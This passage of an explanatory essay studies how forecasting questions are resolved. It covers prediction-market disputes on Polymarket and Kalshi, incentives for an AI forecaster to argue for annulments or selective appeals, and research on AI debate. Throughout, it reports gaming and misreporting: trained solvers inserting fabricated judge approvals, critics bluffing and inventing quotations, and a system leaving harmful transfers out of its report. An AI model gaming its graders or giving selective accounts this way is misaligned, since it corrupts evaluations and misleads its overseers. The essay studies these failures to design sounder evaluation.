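Neither study can show how much it would help to draft contracts better. Polymarket's contracts share a lot of standard wording, so comparing them reveals little about contracts drafted to a much higher standard. Late confirmation may start a dispute, as Wen, Zhou and Huang suggest, but a rule on disclosure dates could still settle it. The Free Systems correlation may instead overstate the benefit of better wording, because events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write clear rules for. A direct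 test would be to write a loose and a tight version of the same questions, assign them at random to independent resolvers, and compare how often the resolvers disagreed.

### Rules, principles and the missing vase

David Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* compares drafting forecasting questions to accounting. American accounting standards rely heavily on detailed rules, so most of the work is done in advance. International standards lean more on general principles, such as honesty and consistency, and leave more to be decided as cases arise. An accountant who ends the financial year on 18 December to hide a loss on the 23rd violates such principles even if no rule fixes the date. A rules-based system would need a rule about that date and a further rule for each new trick.

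Manheim thinks that rules are most useful where people need predictability or can't trust the person making the decision. Companies put pressure on their accountants, which is a reason to give accountants less discretion. An AI system that can send its grader a well-argued objection to every bad score would create similar pressure, so by his reasoning its evaluators should favor rules, though they would still have to trust whoever wrote the rules.

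His principles are harder to apply to the shutdown market. He argues that if a source becomes useless for reasons unrelated to the question's purpose, the resolver should care about what really happened. He later told a commenter that intent should settle ambiguous wording but not override clear wording. The first principle favours traders who chose 12 November, while the second favours those who chose the 13th. The commenter objected that wording can be clear to one reader and unclear to another. An advocate would exploit that difference by calling the text ambiguous whenever the intent suited its case.

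Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that detailed rules can cover everything. They compare the reward that guides an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing more terms takes time and money, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. They conclude that flaws in a reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

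Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward does not mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract did not mention vases either would walk around it, because she knows that her employer, a court or her neighbours would hold her responsible. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract. They want AI systems to be able to predict what a community would consider wrong and to weigh it against the reward. A grader could use the same ability to fill gaps in resolution criteria. But a forecaster rewarded only for the recorded outcome could just as easily use its sense of how people read rules to find the most persuasive self-serving interpretation.

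They also explain that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because it can make sense to let a third party fill the gap later, when better information is available. This is the main objection to early drafting. Before the event, people don't know which definition will favour them, but they also don't know which will make sense. Waiting brings better information, but by then everyone has a stake in how the grader uses it.

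Arbel and Hoffman's results offer some hope that readers can infer more from a text than its authors wrote down. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Members of the public were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models' accuracy dropped to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term. But each contract had a correct answer because the parties had agreed on the missing term. If nobody ever considered whether a suit needs a tie, there may be no answer to recover.

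For the hospital plan, completeness could even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can pull effort away from what is hard to measure. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, can encourage them to teach to the test. A precise target for the average wait might lead the system to recommend shorter appointments or to neglect patients whose care takes longer. The hospital could add targets for those problems if it thought of them in time. It could also give waiting time less weight and ask a grader to assess the quality of care, but the system would then have a grader to persuade again.

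## Who decides when the criteria run out

If the hospital has no numerical target for quality of care, somebody will have to judge it afterwards. Prediction markets have the same problem whenever a contract's wording doesn't settle how an event should be counted. A few contracts avoid it. For example, Polymarket settles bets on whether bitcoin's price will rise over a set period by comparing two average prices from a single data feed, with no process for disputes. For other contracts, the platforms hold a vote, decide for themselves, issue a clarification after trading has begun, or decline to pick a winner.

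### A vote of token holders

On Polymarket, anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond, typically $750. The result stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objector must put up a matching bond, and the proposal process then starts again. If someone objects a second time, holders of UMA tokens vote on the result. Traders first post evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours, and the vote takes about another 48 hours.

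The bond discourages idle objections, but not objections from people with a lot of money at stake. The winner of a dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's, according to Polymarket's page on disputes. An objector with no shares in the market therefore gains $375 or loses the $750 bond, and needs a two-in-three chance of winning to break even. A trader whose shares would gain $10,000 from a reversal needs only about a 7% chance, counting one bond.

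Voters also have money at risk. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, they must lock up, or stake, their tokens to take part. When this version of the system launched in 2023, voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, and the lost tokens went to those who had voted correctly. A vote counts as correct if it matches the final result. If fewer than 65% of the staked tokens agree on an answer, the question goes to another round.

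Votes stay hidden until everyone has voted. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* justifies this with the idea of Schelling points, answers that people converge on without consulting each other. In theory, voters who can't collude are most likely to agree on the truth. But they can read the same arguments on Discord before voting. A voter who finds a widely shared brief unconvincing, but expects most others to accept it, protects their stake by voting with them. A brief can therefore succeed by making one answer look likely to win.

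For the same reason, a large majority is weak evidence that a verdict is right. The Block reported that 99% of the voting power backed Yes in the market on a "permanent" peace deal with Iran, while critics said the deal was only an interim measure.

Voters may also have bets on the result. The Wall Street Journal compared Polymarket accounts with blockchain records for the year to spring 2026 and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the market they were voting on. The rules do not prevent this. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

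A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. The Journal's figures show that many of the graders have a reason to be persuaded by one side, but this doesn't show that he is wrong, because a voter with a stake may have voted for the right answer or had too few tokens to affect the result.

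Polymarket's defence is that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. But by the time of the Journal's report in May, more than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes in 2026, more than in all of 2025. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), a study of Polymarket data, found 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. In all but 11, people were still trading within a day after the dispute began. Anyone, including a voter, can therefore buy a stake after seeing how the argument is going.

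One voter, known as Scout, told the Journal that he regularly bet on disputes in which he voted, and he defended doing so. He said that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a question, and that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout sat on the voting committee of UMA.rocks until it dismissed him in April over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied.

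The small penalty partly supports his complaint. At the launch rate, a voter with $100,000 of tokens loses $100 for a wrong vote. If the vote splits 93 to 7 and nobody abstains, a right vote earns about $7.50. These amounts give the voter little reason to spend an afternoon reading evidence. A voter with a large bet on the outcome has much more reason to read it, but also stands to gain from finding arguments for the answer they bet on.

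UMA's protection against corruption is mainly economic. An attacker could buy or bribe a majority, but the tokens would then lose their value. According to the FAQ, the loss would probably not be total, because attackers might sell some tokens before the price collapsed. To limit this, voters must wait seven days to withdraw their stake. These measures make votes expensive to buy, but they don't make voters harder to persuade, which someone can do without owning any tokens.

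### The platform's own judgement

Kalshi settles disputes itself, which gives traders one known decision-maker to hold responsible. It did so after the February 2026 Super Bowl, where the rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show. She danced and moved her lips to the music but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, trading on who would perform reached $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket.

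Polymarket's contract resolved Yes, although Fortune (2026) reported that someone had disputed the result. Under Kalshi's rules, dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument did not count. Cardi B seemed to be singing, but a person familiar with the decision told Front Office Sports (2026) that she might only have been mouthing the words. Kalshi called the case ambiguous and used a rule that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its other rules do not address. It paid 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share, the last prices before it paused trading.

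Kalshi considered those prices "fair value", but the payment was not a refund. A trader who had bought No at 90 cents lost 16 cents a share, while one who had bought at 50 cents gained 24. One Yes trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, and sought about $3,700. The commission replied that platforms operate under their own rulebooks.

A clause like Kalshi's gives the losing side a new argument. An ordinary ruling of No would have paid Yes holders nothing, but they received 26 cents a share because Kalshi found the case ambiguous. They needed to show only that it was unclear whether Cardi B had performed. Settling at the last price also gives traders a reason to push that price up or down if they expect a pause.

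Steptoe advises platforms to limit such discretion and to disclose in advance how they will handle ambiguity. An AI evaluator should be especially wary of using a market price as the recorded outcome, because that rewards a system for agreeing with the crowd. If the recorded outcome is 0.26, a forecast of 0.26 gets a perfect Brier score of 0, regardless of what happened on stage.

### A clarification after the bets

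Strategy disclosed its bitcoin sale on 1 June 2026, a day after the deadline in Polymarket's contract. Trading was still open because of a dispute, and Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student in London, bought thousands of Yes shares. Polymarket then added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

His shares became worthless within seconds, and he lost $35,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In total, 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on a sale. UMA's voters confirmed No after it had been proposed twice and challenged twice.

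Guo argued that the question was whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by 31 May, not whether the sale was publicly known by then. The company's filing dated the sale before the deadline. The Block quotes a broader objection from Galaxy Research, part of a crypto firm, that prediction markets should price events rather than later reinterpretations of the rules. Galaxy Research wanted platforms to lock the criteria when they list a contract.

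Supporters of No replied that Polymarket had refused to consider late information in earlier disputes. They argued that some bets might never settle if new information could always reopen a question. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports Polymarket's explanation that no company statement, blockchain data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed the sale in time.

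The No side had precedent and a valid practical concern, though a disclosure deadline would have addressed that concern. Yes was the more useful verdict for testing whether a system can predict what companies do.

It is unclear how much the note influenced the vote. One trader who said he had lost $500,000 claimed that voters were bound to follow it. Polymarket's documentation says only that voters should consider clarifications, which are not allowed to change the fundamental intent of a question. The vote for No was almost unanimous, but there was no earlier vote to compare it with.

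A market on the release of a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein is a rough comparison. The contract required credible reports attributing the note to Epstein. A judge released a note on 6 May 2026, and *The New York Times* described it as "purportedly" his. According to *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, UMA's voters at first overwhelmingly favoured Yes. Polymarket then pointed out that the experts cited in news articles had not directly authenticated the note. The final vote was No, and several voters gave the clarification as their reason. The article's author had bet on the losing side, and the word "purportedly" gave Polymarket some grounds for doubt. Still, the voters' comments are fairly direct evidence that a clarification can change a verdict.

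An advocate who can persuade whoever writes the clarification may not need to persuade the voters. Polymarket invites traders to request clarifications on Discord. Kalshi also issues clarifications, and one in April 2026 seems to have followed prompting by traders who hoped to profit. It concerned a market on who would officially lead Venezuela on 1 June. US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro in January, and most traders favoured the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. On 16 March, a user called lk6969 posted on Kalshi's Discord forum about a "serious mispricing opportunity". The next day, the same user told a Kalshi employee that it was unclear who met the contract's criteria.

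On 15 April, Kalshi announced that Maduro would win if the contract expired that day, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. The price of Maduro shares jumped. Kalshi said it reviews such questions only under its existing rules, and that traders can't profit from their own reports because they can't predict the outcome.

A trader doesn't need to know what a ruling will be to profit from asking for one. Suppose a share costs 10 cents and there is a 30% chance of a clarification that makes it worth a dollar. Its expected value is at least 30 cents, so a trader can buy first, then ask for a ruling and expect to profit. Even if the questions are perfectly reasonable, the trader benefits from choosing which ones to ask.

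### Striking the question

Some questions have no good answer. In 2024, UMA's voters had to decide whether Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a cryptocurrency. They chose No, which Hart Lambur told DL News was "the least bad answer" to an ambiguous question. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship in which only one option could resolve to True, although officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners.

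Annulment seems the natural choice in such cases, because it avoids inventing a verdict. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.134 over 100 questions, so its scores add up to 13.4. One of its forecasts was 0.9, and the event is not going to happen, so that question will contribute 0.81. If the forecaster gets the question annulled, its new average is

(13.4 − 0.81) / 99 ≈ 0.127

Reversing the verdict to Yes would have produced 0.126, barely better. Five successful objections of this kind would lower its average to 0.098.

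The incentive extends beyond confident mistakes. Removing a question improves a forecaster's average whenever the question's score is worse than that average. With an average of 0.134, that includes any forecast more than about 0.37 away from the outcome. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so removing the question helps either way, and the forecaster can expect to gain by objecting before the result is known. Over many questions, a system that could annul the ones it found hard would look more skilful because it was scored only on the easy ones.

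Polymarket has a rarely used alternative that pays each side 50 cents. The table shows how two forecasts of Yes score under this and the other ways of settling a question. Lower scores are better.

| Settlement | Score for a forecast of 0.9 | Score for a forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Last price of 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 50-50 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Annulled | No score | No score |

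Resolving a question 50-50 removes most of the penalty for a confident mistake, so forecasters still have a reason to call the question unclear. It also gives forecasts near 50% an excellent score.

Annulling the question for every forecaster limits the effect on rankings, because rivals who made the same mistake gain equally. But the objector still moves ahead of those who got it right. A better safeguard is for whoever decides whether the criteria cover the case not to know who forecast what. FutureSearch's automated resolvers worked that way and annulled too few questions, but a resolver who hears from losing forecasters could easily annul too many.

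### What an AI evaluator could borrow

An evaluator can choose resolvers who gain nothing from either verdict, which a market with anonymous voters can hardly enforce. The drawback is the lack of effort that Scout complained about. The evaluator could pay resolvers for their time and have someone carefully recheck a sample of their rulings. Paying them to agree with each other would be cheaper, but it would bring back the incentive to guess what the majority will say. A company that grades its own model also has a stake, even if its staff have no bets, because a good score helps sell the model.

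Resolvers with no stake in the result can still be persuaded. A trained model misled people about long passages even though they had no reason to favour its answers. An evaluator can therefore also use blind resolution, in which the resolver sees the criteria and independently gathered evidence, but not the system's forecast or anything it has written about the result.

The price of blindness is that the system can't correct the resolver's mistakes. Suppose a share *e* of the verdicts that go against a system are wrong. If the system can reply, it gets a share *c* of those wrong verdicts corrected, but also overturns a share *s* of the right ones. Hearing from it reduces the number of errors only if

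*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*

Suppose 5% of the adverse verdicts are wrong and the system can get 80% of those corrected. Hearing from the system then does more harm than good if it can also overturn more than about 4% of the correct adverse verdicts. If 30% of the adverse verdicts are wrong, that limit rises to about 34%. Blind resolution therefore suits clear questions, and the case for a hearing gets stronger as resolvers make more mistakes.

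*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests a similar split, in which language models settle most questions and people handle the truly ambiguous ones. Somebody still has to decide which questions are ambiguous, and a losing forecaster will say that its own question is. That decision should also be blind, even if the later hearing is not.

Appeals can distort a score even when every successful appeal is justified. Suppose a resolver makes ten mistakes in 100 questions, five that hurt the system and five that help it. The system gave one answer a probability of 0.9 each time, so each mistake changes its score on that question by 0.8, and the ten cancel out. The system then successfully appeals the five that hurt it. All five corrections are right, but the average score is now 0.04 better than it should be, because nobody has reported the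 five mistakes that helped the system.

A penalty for failed appeals, modelled on Polymarket's bond, would reduce the number of appeals. If losing an appeal added 0.2 to the system's score on a question, a system that had put 0.9 on the wrong side would appeal only when it had more than a 20% chance of winning. But the penalty deters appeals that are likely to fail, whether or not they are right, so the more persuasive a system is, the less the penalty would deter it.

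Blindness does the most harm when the system has information that nobody else has. Suppose the system that wrote the hospital plan also helped carry it out by sending daily advice to each ward. It alone may have information that one ward stopped following the advice in the third month, which would explain why waits there did not fall. A resolver who never hears this might wrongly blame the plan. The system's information may also show that it shortened the queue by advising staff to send difficult cases to another hospital. If the evaluator only invites a report, the system has an incentive to mention the ward and leave out the transfers.

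The evaluator could instead require complete logs from the start and have someone independent extract the relevant facts. That would recover much of the private information without giving the system a chance to argue. But it would take time, whoever summarised the logs would have to decide what mattered, and the system could write its daily entries with a later reader in mind.

If the evaluator wants to hear arguments, it can give both sides the same word limit and deadline. In a prediction market the other side already exists, because every Yes share has a matching No share. A system being graded on its own plan usually has no opponent, so the evaluator has to appoint one and reward it for finding weak arguments and errors that favour the system. The resolver then has twice as much to read. Equal space also doesn't give the two sides equal knowledge, and an opponent without access to the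 logs couldn't discover the transferred patients.

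## The view that an opposing advocate keeps the argument honest

An evaluator who lets a system argue for its own score can appoint a second system to argue against it. Supporters of debate expect this to help because the opponent needs only one successful objection to defeat a false account. If the two systems are equally capable and the judge can follow the exchange, lying should be a losing strategy.

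Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has to defend an answer they think is false, and both may give the same answer.

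### Why one good reply could be enough

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, but some notation shows why they find it plausible. Let *H* be the judge, who returns 1 to accept a claim *q* and 0 to reject it. A lone advocate wins if any argument *x* persuades the judge:

∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1

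An advocate with an opponent wins only if some argument survives every possible reply *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

A false claim will rarely meet the second condition if the opponent can find the right reply and the judge recognises it. But if some reply always persuades the judge, the opponent wins every debate regardless of the facts.

Irving and colleagues extend the pattern to many rounds and compare it with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. A judge who can only check a proof from one advocate can settle problems in a class called NP. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge could settle problems in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real debaters make mistakes and human judges don't follow a fixed algorithm.

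"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the weather. Because each debater picks the point on which the other seems weakest, the judge can learn something from a single line of argument about all the arguments they left out.

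The same approach could check part of the hospital's report. Suppose the system states that 4,096 patients waited a total of 81,920 days, an average of 20 days each, and the opponent thinks the total is too low. The system must then give separate totals for the two halves of the patient list. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and the opponent disputes that half. After twelve rounds of halving, one patient is left, and the judge looks up that patient's record. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers and note that it also suits averages over large data sets. The method needs records that neither side can alter, and it settles only how long people waited, not whether the plan was the reason.

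"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing one pixel each to a judge that could not see the rest. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4%, with 81.5% when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

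*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes early experiments in which people debated questions about a long text for one or two turns. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. The paper also describes a rule from the 2018 proposal that judges should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. This rule can't help against a debater who misleads without saying anything false.

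### Training a critic alongside the solver

We can learn little from a fixed debater about one that has practised on the same judge many thousands of times. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the practised kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another.

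They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same and could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had an answer key, but in the main experiment they used it only for measurement.

The model first writes a solution as the solver, then reads it and writes a short critique as the critic. In both roles it reasons in private before writing, and the judge sees only the finished text. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver without a critic, and another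 on rewards from the answer key.

They were looking for judge hacking, which means learning to win a judge's approval through the judge's errors. A rising reward can't reveal it, because a solver that is getting better at mathematics also earns more. They therefore compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

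*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The invented figures below, for 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, show that MCC falls whichever side fools the judge.

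| Invented case | Correct answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 9 | 0.61 |
| The solver has learned to fool the judge | 69 | 27 | 0.20 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 30 | 1 | 0.39 |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while MCC and accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept MCC steady for much longer. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when rewards came from the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's rewards alone and training on the answer key.

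The two-point gain is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They care more about what happened after the peak, when debate roughly kept its accuracy and the solver without a critic got worse. A trainer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop.

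The solver without a critic had learned to write imaginary comments from the judge and the critic into its solutions, in which both agreed that it had made no errors. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments like these, and by 60% nearly all did. It also declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

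In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver answered 128, assuming that the secretary would always type letter 9 first. The judge misread the solution as putting letter 9 last but still accepted the answer. An opponent could have refuted the solver's assumption with one example in which the secretary types letter 7 after lunch, before letter 9 arrives.

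### What the critic learned

In the debate runs, the critic often pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex, which is close to resolution lawyering. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few. A critic that concedes a correct solution has an expected reward near zero, while a quibble that wins one vote in eight gets 0.125. Training on vote shares therefore encourages objections that would almost never change a majority verdict.

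The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did early in training, but later it rarely conceded anything. Another critic, instructed to find the strongest evidence against the solver, ended up behaving the same way, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

All of these debate runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. This is the failure in which some reply always works on the judge. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint because it can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

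Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the best possible case regardless of the truth. They can tolerate a critic that lies because, after training, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. An evaluator who uses a debate to decide whether a plan worked can't tolerate lies, because the verdict goes into the score and a critic that wins by lying makes the score wrong.

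More discussion helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its explanations to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with a critic. The solver's replies also fell short of honest argument, using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

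A further experiment showed that a critic may be able to identify the correct answer without being able to convey it. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

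### A critic with the last word

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, published the same year, in which debate made judge hacking worse. The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, working on the harder problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose during training and, with this judge, ended higher than it did without a critic. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

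The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It complained, for example, that one solution was not a complete proof. Wells and colleagues measured accuracy by the answer, which can be right without a complete proof, so the critic was arguing for a stricter criterion and had not found a mistake in the mathematics. In the longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

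The answers probably improved while the verdicts got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive a higher average reward, so training favours them even though the judge rejects four out of five. Such a judge may be acceptable for training a better solver, but it would ruin a record of whether forecasts came true, because every correct answer it rejected would be scored as wrong.

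Wells and colleagues blame two features of their design, that the critic gained only by persuading the judge the solution was wrong and that it always spoke last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. Irving and colleagues had already listed simultaneous statements as a remedy for unfair turn order, along with holding each debate twice with the order reversed and giving one side extra points, as in Go. The penalty requires the judge to decide which critiques are spurious, and a judge who could do that reliably would not be misled by them. Simultaneous statements avoid this, but either side can still use its last statement to make an accusation that the other can't answer.

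The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so turn order alone can't explain why their judge held up. They point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which left it little to learn about mathematics, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Length may matter too, since a 768-token turn is more than 500 words, several times the limits at Google DeepMind, where unrestricted critics also overwhelmed the judge. The decline was slower when Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as judge, so the judge's ability probably affected its speed. The cause remains uncertain because neither team varied all these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues reported only one random seed for each setting.

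### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics without training them. A strong model answered programming or visual logic problems and argued for its answers, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. The researchers then added a critic, played by the strong model, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

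They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong answers. If 60.5% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 60.5% of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 0.38. The table shows how much adding a critic changed the score, in hundredths of a point.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the solver can solve | Problems the judge can solve | Change in macro-F1 |
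|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt but remained clear. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, without making it reject many more correct ones.

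Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. A big difference in problem-solving ability was not enough, since the smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap than the larger pair but gained nothing. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to summarise. The study covered only five pairs, and both conditions failed together in two of them, so it can't show which condition matters more.

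Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by selecting from a large pool of answers. For each problem, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, then had a weaker model score the results. To apply pressure on the solver, they calculated what would happen if it made *n* random draws from its *N* solutions and submitted the one that the judge liked best. The solution ranked *k*th from the bottom then has a probability of

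(*k*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite comes up about 18% of the time instead of 2%.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference, so an ordinary critique seemed to provide most of the benefit. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them. The main Arcadia Alignment analysis covered only 28 problems, and its judge gave each score without reasoning first.

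Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. One possible explanation for the difference is that selection can only pick from answers the model already produces, while training can teach the solver a new trick that works repeatedly on the same critic. Such tricks seem to carry over easily between problems. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, skill at convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did.

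Before relying on a critic, an evaluator could use questions with known answers to test Elasky and colleagues' two conditions: that the critic spots false accounts more often than the judge does alone, and that the judge checks what the critic tells it. But all these experiments used tasks with an answer key. It is much less clear what it would mean for a critic to know better than the judge what "suit" means.

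### The suit dispute as a debate

Suppose two equally capable systems had debated the market on Zelenskyy's suit. The table shows some of the branches that their argument could follow.

| Claim | Reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| He wore the outfit before the deadline | The photographs might be older | The date of the summit |
| Reuters called it a suit | Reuters wrote "suit-style jackets" | The article |
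| Credible outlets agreed that it was a suit | Several chose other words | The articles, plus a rule on how much agreement makes a consensus |
| An earlier market ruled on the same clothes | The press coverage has changed | The earlier verdict, plus a rule on whether new coverage matters |
| A suit is a matching jacket and trousers | A suit also needs a shirt and tie | Nothing that either side can look up |

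Debate should work well on the first two branches. Someone arguing against the unsigned brief for the Yes side could have quoted the Reuters article, and the judge would have needed to check one sentence instead of some fifty sources. If the judge held the false entry about Reuters against the whole brief, as the 2018 rule recommends, padding the list would have been a bad idea.

In the last row, neither side has to say anything false, so the opponent has no lie to expose. The debate can end with two accurate statements about how people use the word. Irving and colleagues warned that their theoretical results may not hold "if humans cannot formalize their criteria for judgment".

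A debater who is losing on the facts has good reason to move to this branch. The Yes side could drop its list of sources and start discussing cloth. Irving and colleagues would count a change of argument as an admission of defeat, which blocks this move if the judge enforces the rule. But a debater who expects trouble over the facts can avoid the rule by starting with the definition.

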